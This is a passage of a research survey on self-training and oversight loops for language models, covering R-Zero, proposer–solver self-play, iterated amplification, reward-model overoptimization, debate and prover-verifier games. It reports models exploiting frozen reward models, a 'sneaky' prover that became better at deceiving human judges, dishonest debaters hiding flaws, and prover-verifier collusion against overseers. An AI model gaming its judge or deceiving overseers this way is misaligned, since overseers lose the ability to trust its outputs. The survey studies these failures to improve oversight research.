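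Variety also matters when a model writes its own training questions. In R-Zero, a *challenger* model writes mathematics questions and a *solver* learns from its own majority answers to them. The challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's responses match the majority answer, which suggests that the question is suitably difficult. To keep the questions varied, R-Zero lowers the reward for a question that shares wording with others in the same batch.

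Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty fell over five rounds of training while the questions became more repetitive. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. It was instructed to count doubtful cases as duplicates, so both percentages may be too high, but that less easily explains the rise. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the solver's average on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, close to the 42.6% it scored before training.

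Li and colleagues call this problem a *diversity illusion* and distinguish two forms. In the local form, questions differ within a batch but repeat those of earlier rounds, much as a GAN's generator can return to clusters it has left. In the surface form, questions are worded differently but test the same skill. For example, two questions might require solving the same kind of linear equations, though one asks how many rabbits and chickens there are given 35 heads and 94 legs, and the other asks how many cars there are given the total number of vehicles and wheels.

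The R-Diverse method therefore compares solution procedures. A separate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another model turns the program into a vector. R-Diverse penalizes the challenger if this vector is close to others from the same round or to those in a memory of earlier rounds. The solver also trains on some of the questions from this memory.

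With R-Diverse, the solver's average kept rising and reached 52.6% in the fifth round. The share of judged duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory penalty lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and returning to comparisons of wording lowered it by 2.1, so both parts seem to help. However, the run was short, with only 75 solver updates over the five rounds.

R-Diverse also does not change how the labels are produced. They still come from the solver's majority vote, and the Python programs measure similarity without checking answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not suit subjects that are hard to express as code. For example, an essay question about the causes of a war has no obvious program to compare.

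### Variety in text is not variety in meaning

Researchers can measure an encoder's variance directly from the vectors that a later classifier will use. They have no equally direct measure of variety in text, because counting different words or tokens doesn't show whether the ideas differ.

Even a model's token entropy, which measures how unpredictable its next-token choices are, can mislead a trainer about how varied its solutions are. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single sample from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered the chance that at least one of 16 samples was right from 83.6% to 78.5%. The self-distilled model had higher token entropy than a model trained with GRPO, even though the GRPO model produced more varied solutions.

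Encoders and language models also need variety in different places during training. An encoder should give different images different vectors and two views of one image the same vector. Similarly, a fully trained language model should give the right answer to a mathematics question in every sample, and its answers should differ between questions only as the questions require. But the exploration terms add variety among the answers to one question. This can keep a right answer available while the model is unsure, but it can get in the way once the model has learned the answer.

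One could instead require a model's answers to agree across wordings of the same question and vary between questions, which would be closer to VICReg. But a model could meet both requirements and still get every answer wrong, for example by solving each problem correctly and then adding one to the result.

If an encoder shifted every embedding by the same amount, the error would hardly matter, because a linear probe could learn to correct for it from a few labelled examples. Self-supervised training only has to preserve the distinctions between images, since someone supplies the labels afterwards. A language model's answer goes straight to the user or the next model in the loop, so training also has to make the answer correct.

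## How much do external checks and human judgement change?

Training a model towards correct answers requires an *external anchor*, a source of correctness that the model can't alter. If the tasks are computer programs, the anchor is easy to obtain, because anyone can run a program and see what it outputs. The trainer can use the anchor in the reward, so that only correct answers earn points, and in a *data gate*, a filter on which model-generated tasks enter the training pool.

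### Checking the tasks or checking the answers

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares these two uses in *proposer–solver self-play*, where a model writes tasks for itself and learns by solving them. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles under different prompts. As the proposer, it writes a Python function and an input, and as the solver, it predicts the output.

The solver's reward has two versions. The *grounded* reward is 1 if the prediction matches the program's real output and 0 if it doesn't. The *intrinsic* reward measures self-consistency as the share of 16 attempts that give the same answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy on eight fresh attempts, so it is higher for tasks that the solver gets wrong more often. This accuracy is measured against the program's real output in the grounded version and against the output the proposer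 gave in the intrinsic version.

The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in the right format enters the pool.

Pu and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings, first in Python and then in a tiny language they designed as a control. The language has 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, for combining two whole-number variables. Each valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. The model had not seen the language in pretraining. The table gives accuracy after training.

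| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Twin language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
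| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the outcome depended on the gate. A solver rewarded only for agreement still reached 0.67 with the gate on, but every model fell below 0.01 with it off, including those whose solver was rewarded for the true output. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarizes the finding as collapse by default when either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails. The table contradicts the claim about grounding, since rewarding agreement did not cause collapse as long as the gate was on.

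Comparing Python with the twin language separates two causes of failure. Without a gate, the Python proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. The "true" output of such a program is partly noise, so a solver rewarded for matching it learns very little. In the twin language, which has no ambiguous programs, the grounded solvers stayed near the baseline of 0.53, as expected if ambiguity had caused their failure in Python. That failure therefore came from a fault in the environment. The solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed in both languages, so their failure is an optimization artifact.

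Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is sufficient without the gate holds only for Python. In the twin language, the true-output reward prevented collapse without the gate, though it didn't clearly produce learning. The test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. A score of 0.58 without the gate is therefore hard to distinguish from 0.60 with it, but the fall to 0.18 is far too large to be noise.

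### What the gate does to the trivial optimum

The gate doesn't remove the trivial optimum. A solver that answers "0" to every program gets full marks for agreement, however clean the programs are. A grounded proposer also gets nearly full marks, because the solver is nearly always wrong. Yet the gated models didn't reach that optimum in runs of up to 700 steps. The gate resembles SimSiam's stop-gradient, which also leaves a collapsed solution possible but keeps training from reaching it in practice.

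Clean tasks may not always be enough to prevent collapse. The mathematics problems in DAPO have definite answers, yet training on them without an answer key still led to collapse. The most stable of He and colleagues' runs lasted about 1,000 steps, longer than any of Pu and colleagues' runs. Predicting a program's output may also be easier than solving a competition problem, which would make the most common answer right more often.

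The gate may also help by keeping the pool small. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. The most strongly anchored model learned quickly until about step 160, improved more slowly until step 440 by replaying old tasks, and then stopped improving. He et al. found that small sets of problems resist collapse, so part of the gate's benefit could come from repetition. A run that admitted the same number of tasks without checking them would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of checking.

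### A leaking gate

Pu and colleagues then changed the gate to admit a fraction ε of the programs that failed the check. Neither reward used the true output. At ε = 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20, but it was 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

Anyone watching only a broader average over several kinds of task would have missed this collapse. That average was 0.329 at ε = 0.40, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

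For a fixed set of tasks, a theory by Rad and colleagues predicts that training works as long as the checker accepts good work more often than bad. By that standard, any ε below 1 should be safe. Pu and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to feedback, in which the bad tasks that get in also change what the proposer writes next. The comparison is loose because the theory covers checking answers, while the gate checks tasks.

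The exact threshold is uncertain. In one run the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at ε = 0.05. That run's accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a gate that stayed strict. But the run that leaked at the same rate from the beginning ended at 0.668, and it is hard to see why a later leak should do more harm. The difference may be due to large variation between runs.

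With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the Python solver collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing clean, well-structured tasks, on which the solver reaches a false consensus fastest. However, they also write that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which would suggest the opposite result. In the twin language, the solver finished higher with the grounded proposer (0.38) than with the ungrounded one (0.18). The evidence for the paradox is therefore weak, but all four runs show that using the true output in the proposer's reward doesn't protect a solver whose own reward is agreement.

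### Correct rewards can still reduce variety

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examines the Absolute Zero Reasoner, an earlier proposer–solver system that checks its tasks and answers by running code. Despite these checks, token entropy fell during training in models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. It fell less in the smaller model when the researchers stopped training the proposer. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared weights, but they didn't compare runs with the same total number of updates.

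The trained models beat the originals when given a few attempts per problem, but did worse when given many, though that second difference wasn't statistically significant. This looks like sharpening rather than collapse, since the models got better at finding answers they could already reach. Chae and colleagues also tried rewarding the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right half the time, as R-Zero does. This hardly affected entropy and lowered accuracy by 2%.

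### Human decomposition as an anchor

In iterated amplification, the anchor is a person's way of breaking a question down. One of the five test problems that Christiano and colleagues used shows how this works. A permutation σ shuffles 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after k shuffles, for k between 2 and 63. The decomposition halves the number of shuffles:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big),\qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x)=\sigma\big(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))\big)$$

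To find where x goes after 12 shuffles, the overseer asks the current model where x goes after six, then asks where that item goes after six more.

A second model, the imitator, learns the overseer's part from records of these exchanges and produces the training answers together with the current model.

At first the model answers at random. But the overseer can always look up the correct result of a single shuffle, so it can work out two or three shuffles without the model's help. The model learns those answers, the overseer then uses them to work out four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63.

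This anchor removes the trivial optimum. If the model gives the same answer to every question, the training targets for two shuffles still come from lookups, so they differ from the model's answers and training corrects it. Once the model is right about two and three shuffles, the targets for four to seven are right too. If the decomposition is exact and the imitator copies it perfectly, only a model that answers every question correctly matches all its own targets.

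On all five problems, amplification did nearly as well as training on true answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the overseer per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The computation per question roughly doubled.

Christiano and colleagues also used safeguards that resemble those for encoders. They generated targets using an average of the model's weights over about 1,000 batches, much like BYOL's slowly updated teacher, and early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. The overseer returned "?" when subanswers were inconsistent. The system raised the difficulty once the model correctly predicted 85% of its targets, excluding any that were "?". Otherwise, the model could have advanced just by learning when the overseer would return "?".

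OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) reports that its experiments used a hand-written algorithm as the overseer because a real human would have introduced complications. The experiments therefore show that a correct decomposition can anchor training, but not that people can supply one for a messy problem.

The closest later test with people is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). The model summarized short passages, then combined the summaries level by level until it had summarized the whole book. The book summaries contained much of the important information but often read like lists of events. Training at the higher levels was difficult, and a fixed decomposition was a poor fit for books such as mysteries, where an early detail may only later prove important. Few studies have tested amplification directly since. *A Benchmark for Scalable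 Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists amplification among proposed oversight methods, but all five earlier experiments it reviews are about debate.

### How errors pass from one round to the next

A simple calculation shows how quickly errors could build up. Suppose the model copies its targets with an error rate e, and every longer question needs two correct subanswers. If a_d is its accuracy on questions that need d halvings, then a₁ = 1 − e and

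$$a_{d+1}=(1-e)\,a_d^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_d=(1-e)^{2^d-1}$$

With an error rate of 1%, accuracy is 99% for two or three shuffles but only 73% for 32 to 63 shuffles, which need five halvings. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises accuracy for 32 to 63 shuffles to 97%.

Christiano and colleagues found that the targets at each depth were only slightly less accurate than the model's answers one level down. The calculation is probably too pessimistic because it assumes the model copies every wrong target. If the errors are scattered at random, the right answer is still the most common one, and a network that has seen many examples can learn it.

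Systematic errors don't average out in this way. In one example from the book project, a passage read on its own looked like a request for a woman's hand in marriage, and the model summarized it as one, though the wider context didn't support this reading. A model that later sees only the summary can't recover what the passage meant.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* suggests pairing amplification with regular oversight, in which the current model helps the human inspect it whenever the training target changes. But the human depends on the model for subanswers, so the inspection can miss an error that also affects those subanswers.

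*CycleDistill* (2025) repeatedly trains a model on its own translations. In its experiments, introducing wrong or misaligned translations in one cycle lowered quality by up to 30 or 40 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of how well character sequences match a reference translation. Later cycles compounded the damage, but fine-tuning on accurate data could repair much of it. *ReSAIL* (2026) aims to prevent decline by adding a term to repeated self-distillation that preserves earlier behaviour. Its agents sustained their gains for three cycles in two simulated environments, but three cycles are too few to rule out a later decline.

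### An earlier warning and its assumptions

Researchers have had a similar argument about *model collapse*, the decline of generative models that learn from the output of earlier ones. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined 28 papers on it and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the loss of rare cases. Many of the most alarming results came from assuming that developers delete all existing data with each generation and train only on the latest model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues object that, in practice, existing data remains available after a model is trained.

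The assumption matters even when the task is only to estimate the mean of a bell curve. Suppose the first generation estimates it from n real samples, and each later generation draws n new samples from its predecessor's estimate. To keep the example simple, hold the variance fixed at σ². If each generation sees only the newest samples, every round adds an error with variance σ²/n. If it keeps all the earlier samples, the newest batch is only 1/t of the data in round t, so its error counts for only 1/t² as much. The expected squared error after t rounds is

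$$\text{replacing: }\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,t\qquad\quad\text{accumulating: }\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{t^2}\Big)<1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 100 samples per round, the error after 100 rounds is σ² when the data are replaced and about 0.016σ² when they accumulate. Only 1% of the accumulated data are real by then. Schaeffer and colleagues review work showing the same pattern in more realistic models, where error grows without limit under replacement but not under accumulation.

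Some of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. In one experiment, a StyleGAN2 model's error, measured by FID, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues still expect model-generated data to make models lose some rare cases. They note that the results on accumulation concern average error and don't settle what happens to variety. They are also writing about pretraining on web-scale data, and an oversight loop can be closer to the assumption they reject, that old data are discarded. Christiano and colleagues discarded each question and answer after training on it about ten times, but their model didn't drift from the truth because lookups supplied correct information in every round. Pu and colleagues' pool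 could hold 16,384 tasks, including old ones, but without a gate it filled with bad tasks. Keeping old data therefore helps only if enough of those data are sound, and a loop can do without old data if it keeps receiving correct information.

### Questions that no program can check

Running a program can leave part of a model's work unchecked. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write a word problem, a formal version of it and code that solves the formal version. In a second role, the model sees only the word problem and has to reconstruct the formal version and the code. Running the code can show that the formal problem has a solution, but not that it matches the word problem. If the word problem has "at least 40 hours" and the code has "at most 40", the code still runs and gives the same output every time.

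Even the test for a repeatable answer doesn't work for open-ended questions. A good question about the causes of a war has many good answers, so a gate that required identical ones would reject it. If a model were used to judge whether the question was sound, the check would no longer be independent of the models in the loop.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with a separate reward model. One copy of the language model writes instructions meant to lower the reward, and another writes responses meant to raise it. The reward model stays frozen, so it counts as an external anchor, but some runs still degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one particular reward model, the copy writing responses often answered in Python code regardless of the instruction.

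Their remedy was to have the original language model score each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear, and to add this score to both players' rewards. They report that training could then continue effectively without limit. In their main comparison, the model trained with this score won 40.6% of the time against the original, compared with 40.1% for the model trained without it and 40.9% for the model trained on real instructions. But the Python habit appeared with a different reward model, so these figures don't show how well the remedy prevents nonsense.

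Written criteria seem to make model judges more reliable. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine judges on 150 examples where length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a rubric and from 0.64 to 0.84 with one. Even with a rubric, the best judge was wrong about one time in six, though the judges would probably do better on ordinary work because these examples were deliberately difficult. A gate that admitted bad tasks at that rate would be in the range where Pu and colleagues' solver reward had already diverged from accuracy, although choosing the better answer is a different job from filtering tasks.

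Human-written text offers other partial anchors. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a system called SPICE, in which one role writes questions from a collection of documents and the source text is used to check the answers. This extends checking to many factual questions, but only where a document contains the answer. Human examples can also widen the range of questions, though they don't verify the answers. Yu and colleagues measured the effective number of different kinds of query and found that the most varied model scored 12.0 without examples, and that prompting with a whole human-written dataset raised the score to 29.1.

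People might still be able to check the small steps toward an answer when they can't verify the answer itself, as amplification proposes. Researchers could measure how well this works on Python tasks, where the correct outputs are known. They could hide the interpreter from human gatekeepers, let the gatekeepers use a model's help to decide which programs to admit, and compare the share of bad programs that get through with the leak rates at which training failed.

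## Do the GAN lessons hold for debate and prover-verifier training?

When no program can check a model's work, another model may have to, and training the two together is much like training a GAN. Barak and Edelman argue in an essay that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. In the comments, one commenter imagined a model that writes code and another that tests it, trained with opposed rewards. He wrote that jointly trained models might collapse into a bad equilibrium, as GANs do, but that this was well understood. The commenter was evidently Barak, since he mentions his own blog post on longtermism and the essay refers readers to Barak's posts on that subject.

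Another commenter disagreed, arguing that collapse between such models would work very differently from collapse in GANs and would depend on how people split up the work and how well they could judge one model with another's help. Barak replied that he had meant only that the problem was well known, not that anyone had solved it. He warned that if a supervisor learns to judge a model while the model learns to please the supervisor, the two can drift away from good outputs together. His example was a language model trained against a second model that predicts human ratings. Human ratings improve at first, but with too much training the predicted ratings keep rising while the real ones fall.

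The writer of a further reply objected that GAN mode collapse is "largely unrelated" to this effect, because the predictor of human ratings had learned only from the original model's outputs, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps receiving new ones. He calls the experiments "our setting", so he must be one of the researchers who ran them, probably Leo Gao, who announced the paper on a related forum as leogao.

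### A frozen judge and a moving one

The experiments are those of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first circulated in 2022. Human ratings are expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labelled the data for a second reward model, the proxy, and the researchers then optimized a language model against the proxy while watching the gold score. One way to optimize is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

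$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors undo it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 148 samples, and returns to zero at d = 4. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

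*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that in this setting, penalizing drift from the original model didn't change the gold score at each KL distance, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier. The experiments probably also understate the problem, because they treat the gold labels as the truth and, as leogao notes, leave out any mismatch between those labels and what people actually want.

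Suppose a proxy judge overrates long, confident answers. If the proxy is frozen, the language model learns to write them and nothing corrects the mistake. If people rate the new answers and the proxy learns from those ratings, it stops overrating them, and the language model has to find another weakness. The forum reply therefore predicted that retraining would reduce β. But the language model can keep moving from one weakness to the next as the proxy is retrained, as a GAN's generator moves between clusters.

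Frozen judges remain a problem in practice. In course slides on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert says that the training reward usually keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. Some of Kuba and colleagues' self-play runs also degenerated against a frozen reward model. So the reply was right that over-optimization and mode collapse have different causes. Barak's warning still holds for oversight loops that retrain the judge, because retraining avoids over-optimization against a frozen judge but introduces the GAN problem of mode collapse.

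### Who learns, who is opposed and who goes first

Which GAN lessons apply depends on the game. In the table, the player that goes first commits to a strategy, and the other responds as well as it can.

| Game | What learns | Payoffs | Order that favours the intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | The policy | The judge has none | The judge is fixed in advance |
| GAN | Generator and discriminator | Opposed | Generator first |
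| Debate | Two debaters, often copies of one model | Opposed | None, since the debaters have the same role |
| Prover-verifier training | Prover and verifier | Shared on correct answers, opposed on wrong ones | Verifier first |

Debate training can cycle because the debaters compete with each other. Both debaters also try to persuade the same judge, which may be a frozen model, so both can learn to exploit the same weakness in it. The average reward won't show this, because two copies of one model each win half the time on average, whether their arguments are excellent or only flatter the judge. To detect the problem, someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with known answers.

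### The verifier should commit first

Anil and colleagues studied prover-verifier games with simultaneous and sequential moves, and narrowed them down to versions that provably have the intended equilibria. A small example shows why the order of moves matters.

Suppose 70% of the prover's programs work. Each working program has a proof that the verifier can check, and a broken program has none. The verifier earns a point for each correct verdict, and the prover earns a point for each approval.

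If the verifier commits first, its best rule is to approve only programs with a valid proof. The prover then does best by showing every proof it has. The verifier is right every time, and the prover earns 0.7 points per program.

If the prover commits first, it does better by never showing a proof. The verifier can't tell the programs apart, so it approves them all, which is right 70% of the time. The prover scores a full point per program, while the verifier averages only 0.7. If neither commits first, both outcomes are equilibria, because neither player can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

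In the bad equilibrium the verifier approves everything, as it would at the trivial optimum of a scheme that rewards agreement. But here the verifier's objective gives careful checking a higher score than approving everything. This is therefore a failure to converge to the good equilibrium, even though both models have stopped changing.

The starting point helps decide which equilibrium training reaches. Let c be the share of its proofs that the prover shows. Approving programs that come without a proof raises the verifier's score if

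$$0.7\,(1-c)>0.3$$

which holds when c is below about 57%. Suppose the prover starts at 40% and the verifier approves half of all programs, with or without a proof, and both adjust these rates by following their gradients. The verifier gains 0.28 points per unit increase in its approval rate for proven programs, and 0.12 for unproven ones. It therefore starts to favour proofs, which rewards the prover for showing more of them. If the prover learns fast enough, it passes 57% and the verifier turns against unproven programs. If the verifier learns much faster, it ends up approving everything before the prover has changed.

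This is the opposite of the GAN advice to let the discriminator learn faster than the generator. The verifier corresponds to the discriminator, but in this example a fast verifier leads to the bad equilibrium. The example is very simple, and a real verifier also has to learn what a valid proof looks like. Still, the example is a reason to work out which player should commit first before copying a learning-rate schedule from GANs.

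Anil and colleagues' experiments suggest that training can reach the good equilibrium on small problems. They trained provers and verifiers on two algorithmic tasks, then froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages directly to convince it. The verifier's decisions remained reliable, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies failed under this kind of optimization. However, the two tasks were far simpler than judging free text.

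### Training in rounds

In each round of Kirchner and colleagues' training, the verifier is fixed while the provers learn to convince it, so in that sense the verifier goes first. But its training doesn't account for how the provers will respond, and it is trained on their tricks only in the next round.

The wrong solutions from their "sneaky" prover also make the bad equilibrium less attractive. In the example above, suppose extra broken programs lower the share of working programs to 50%. Approving an unproven program is then the better choice only if 0.5(1 − c) is more than 0.5, which is never true. A steady supply of wrong solutions therefore keeps the verifier checking proofs even when the ordinary prover has become very good. It also helps the verifier keep its ability to spot bugs.

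In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the training made helpful solutions clearer but also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. The dataset's answer key gave the verifier a fixed standard, much as real images do for a GAN's discriminator, so the results don't show that a verifier trained on another model's opinions would improve similarly.

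### What debate training has achieved

The clearest success of debate training comes from Arnesen, Rein and Michael's 2024 paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained models to win debates about long reading passages, using data from the models' own debates. A language model judge answered questions more accurately when the debaters had this training. Training a *consultant*, a single model that argues to a judge with no opponent, brought no such improvement. Both kinds of training reward persuasion, so the comparison suggests that the opponent matters.

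Most other debate experiments test whether a debate helps a judge, without training any model on the verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that Khan and colleagues (2024) found gains when only the debaters could read the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when a weak judge could see all the information. In the first case a debater can help just by quoting the passage, but in the second it has to help the judge reason.

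Elasky and colleagues tested the second case on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which balances performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

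| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant |

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. All five strong models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone didn't predict whether debate would help.

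The judges also used the critic differently. Elasky and colleagues counted how often the judge had done its own checking in transcripts where it reached the right verdict. In the three successful pairs, judges checked in at least 78% of cases under every format. With gpt-oss, the rate was 67–82% without a critic but 16–31% with one, because the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Nobody had trained these judges to approve or to defer, so this loss of checking can't be a training collapse. It may just be easier for a weak judge to report what a stronger model said.

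Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that these two conditions are hard to separate from general ability with only five pairs. But the result complicates the case for adversarial training. The critic was free to agree, and both models could win, so the game wasn't zero-sum. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing, and in the successful pairs the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time without them. At least when labelling answers, the benefit came from a second opinion, and the contest between the models added very little. Rebuttals might still help during training, which the experiment didn't test.

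It also leaves open how accurate the better labels would remain once a model trains on them. In the successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7.3–10.0 points, and this is the kind of error a policy learns to exploit. But an average measured before training can make a judge look much safer than it is. Suppose a judge approves one kind of wrong answer 5% of the time and another kind 60% of the time. If only one wrong answer in eleven is of the second kind, the judge approves 10% of wrong answers overall. A policy that can't find the right answer will learn to write the second kind, and the share of its wrong answers that the judge approves will climb towards 60%.

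### The guarantee for prover-estimator debate

Debate has another weakness that better labels don't remove, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many subclaims and hide the flaw where finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. The honest debater may know the argument is wrong but be unable to point to the faulty step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to deal with it. Guan and Hou describe the procedure and test it on language models in *When Debate Fails* (2026). One model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses the subclaim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim. They stop when a claim is simple enough for a trusted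 checker, the oracle, to decide.

The estimator now only has to give probabilities that are right on average, because the prover gains from errors it can predict. It doesn't have to find the hidden flaw. According to Guan and Hou, an honest prover that breaks claims down properly can expect a positive reward, while a dishonest prover facing a well-calibrated estimator can expect a negative one.

The guarantee requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't greatly change the main claim's probability. Suppose a main claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true, and one of them is false but nobody can tell which. An estimator that gives each subclaim a probability of 99% is well calibrated. But if it treats the subclaims as independent, it gives the main claim a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though that claim is certainly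 false.

The guarantee also assumes that the estimator plays its best response to the way the prover breaks claims down. Guan and Hou gave it a reason to do so with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a probability and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. If a subclaim is true with probability q and the estimator answers p, the expected score is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

A lower score is better, so the best answer is p = q. But a language model still has to learn to give that answer from noisy examples, across thousands of different subclaims, while the prover may be changing the kind of subclaims it writes. The original GAN proof similarly assumed that the discriminator reaches its best response, which often didn't happen in real GANs. A safety argument for debate proposed by Buhl and colleagues in 2025 also assumes that training converges.

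### A test in which the models hardly learned

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. They started the prover and the estimator as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, with a majority vote over repeated checks. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. The estimator learned from the oracle's verdicts in every iteration, while the prover learned by GRPO only in every fifth, so it received at most about 20 updates.

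Neither the estimator nor the prover improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and its Brier score fluctuated. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model barely changed. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion weights did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5.

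We would expect figures like these from models that had learned very little. An estimator that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the truth is. An accuracy of 0.6 is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the subclaims were true. If 60% were, an estimator could reach that accuracy by calling every subclaim true.

The abstract more dramatically describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative equilibria. The results don't support the first part of that description. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have moved away from its starting point and earned more reward, and this one did neither. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The probabilities are uninformative, but nothing shows that training made them so, since a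 small model that can't judge the passage may give such probabilities from the start.

Guan and Hou also call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". The limitations they list make this hard to accept. The models were small, the debates were shallow, the oracle's verdicts were noisy, and nothing in training directly rewarded sensible subclaims. Any of these could have prevented learning even if the game's incentives work in practice. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations, so the larger runs were short too. The experiment also included no deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test the problem prover-estimator debate is meant to solve.

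To test for a structural failure, one could first train the estimator on a fixed set of sensible subclaims until it was well calibrated, then freeze it and see whether a prover could learn to find its remaining mistakes. Guan and Hou propose most of these steps as future work. If the prover couldn't learn even against a frozen estimator, the problem would lie in the models or the reward signal. If it could, but both models got worse once they trained together, that would be good evidence of a mismatch between the game's equilibrium and its learning dynamics.

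The experiment is still a useful warning. The proof assumes an estimator that responds well, which this attempt never produced. Anyone relying on the guarantee would need separate evidence that training had come close to the equilibrium, such as good calibration on claims from provers not seen in training.

### What opposed payoffs can and can't do

Opposed payoffs remove one motive for collusion, because if one debater's gain is always the other's loss, no arrangement can leave both better off. With shared payoffs, both models can gain by acting against the overseer's interests, as in the firm that pays its prover and verifier for agreeing. Prover-verifier training lies in between. Both models gain when the verifier approves a correct solution, but only the prover gains when the verifier approves a wrong one.

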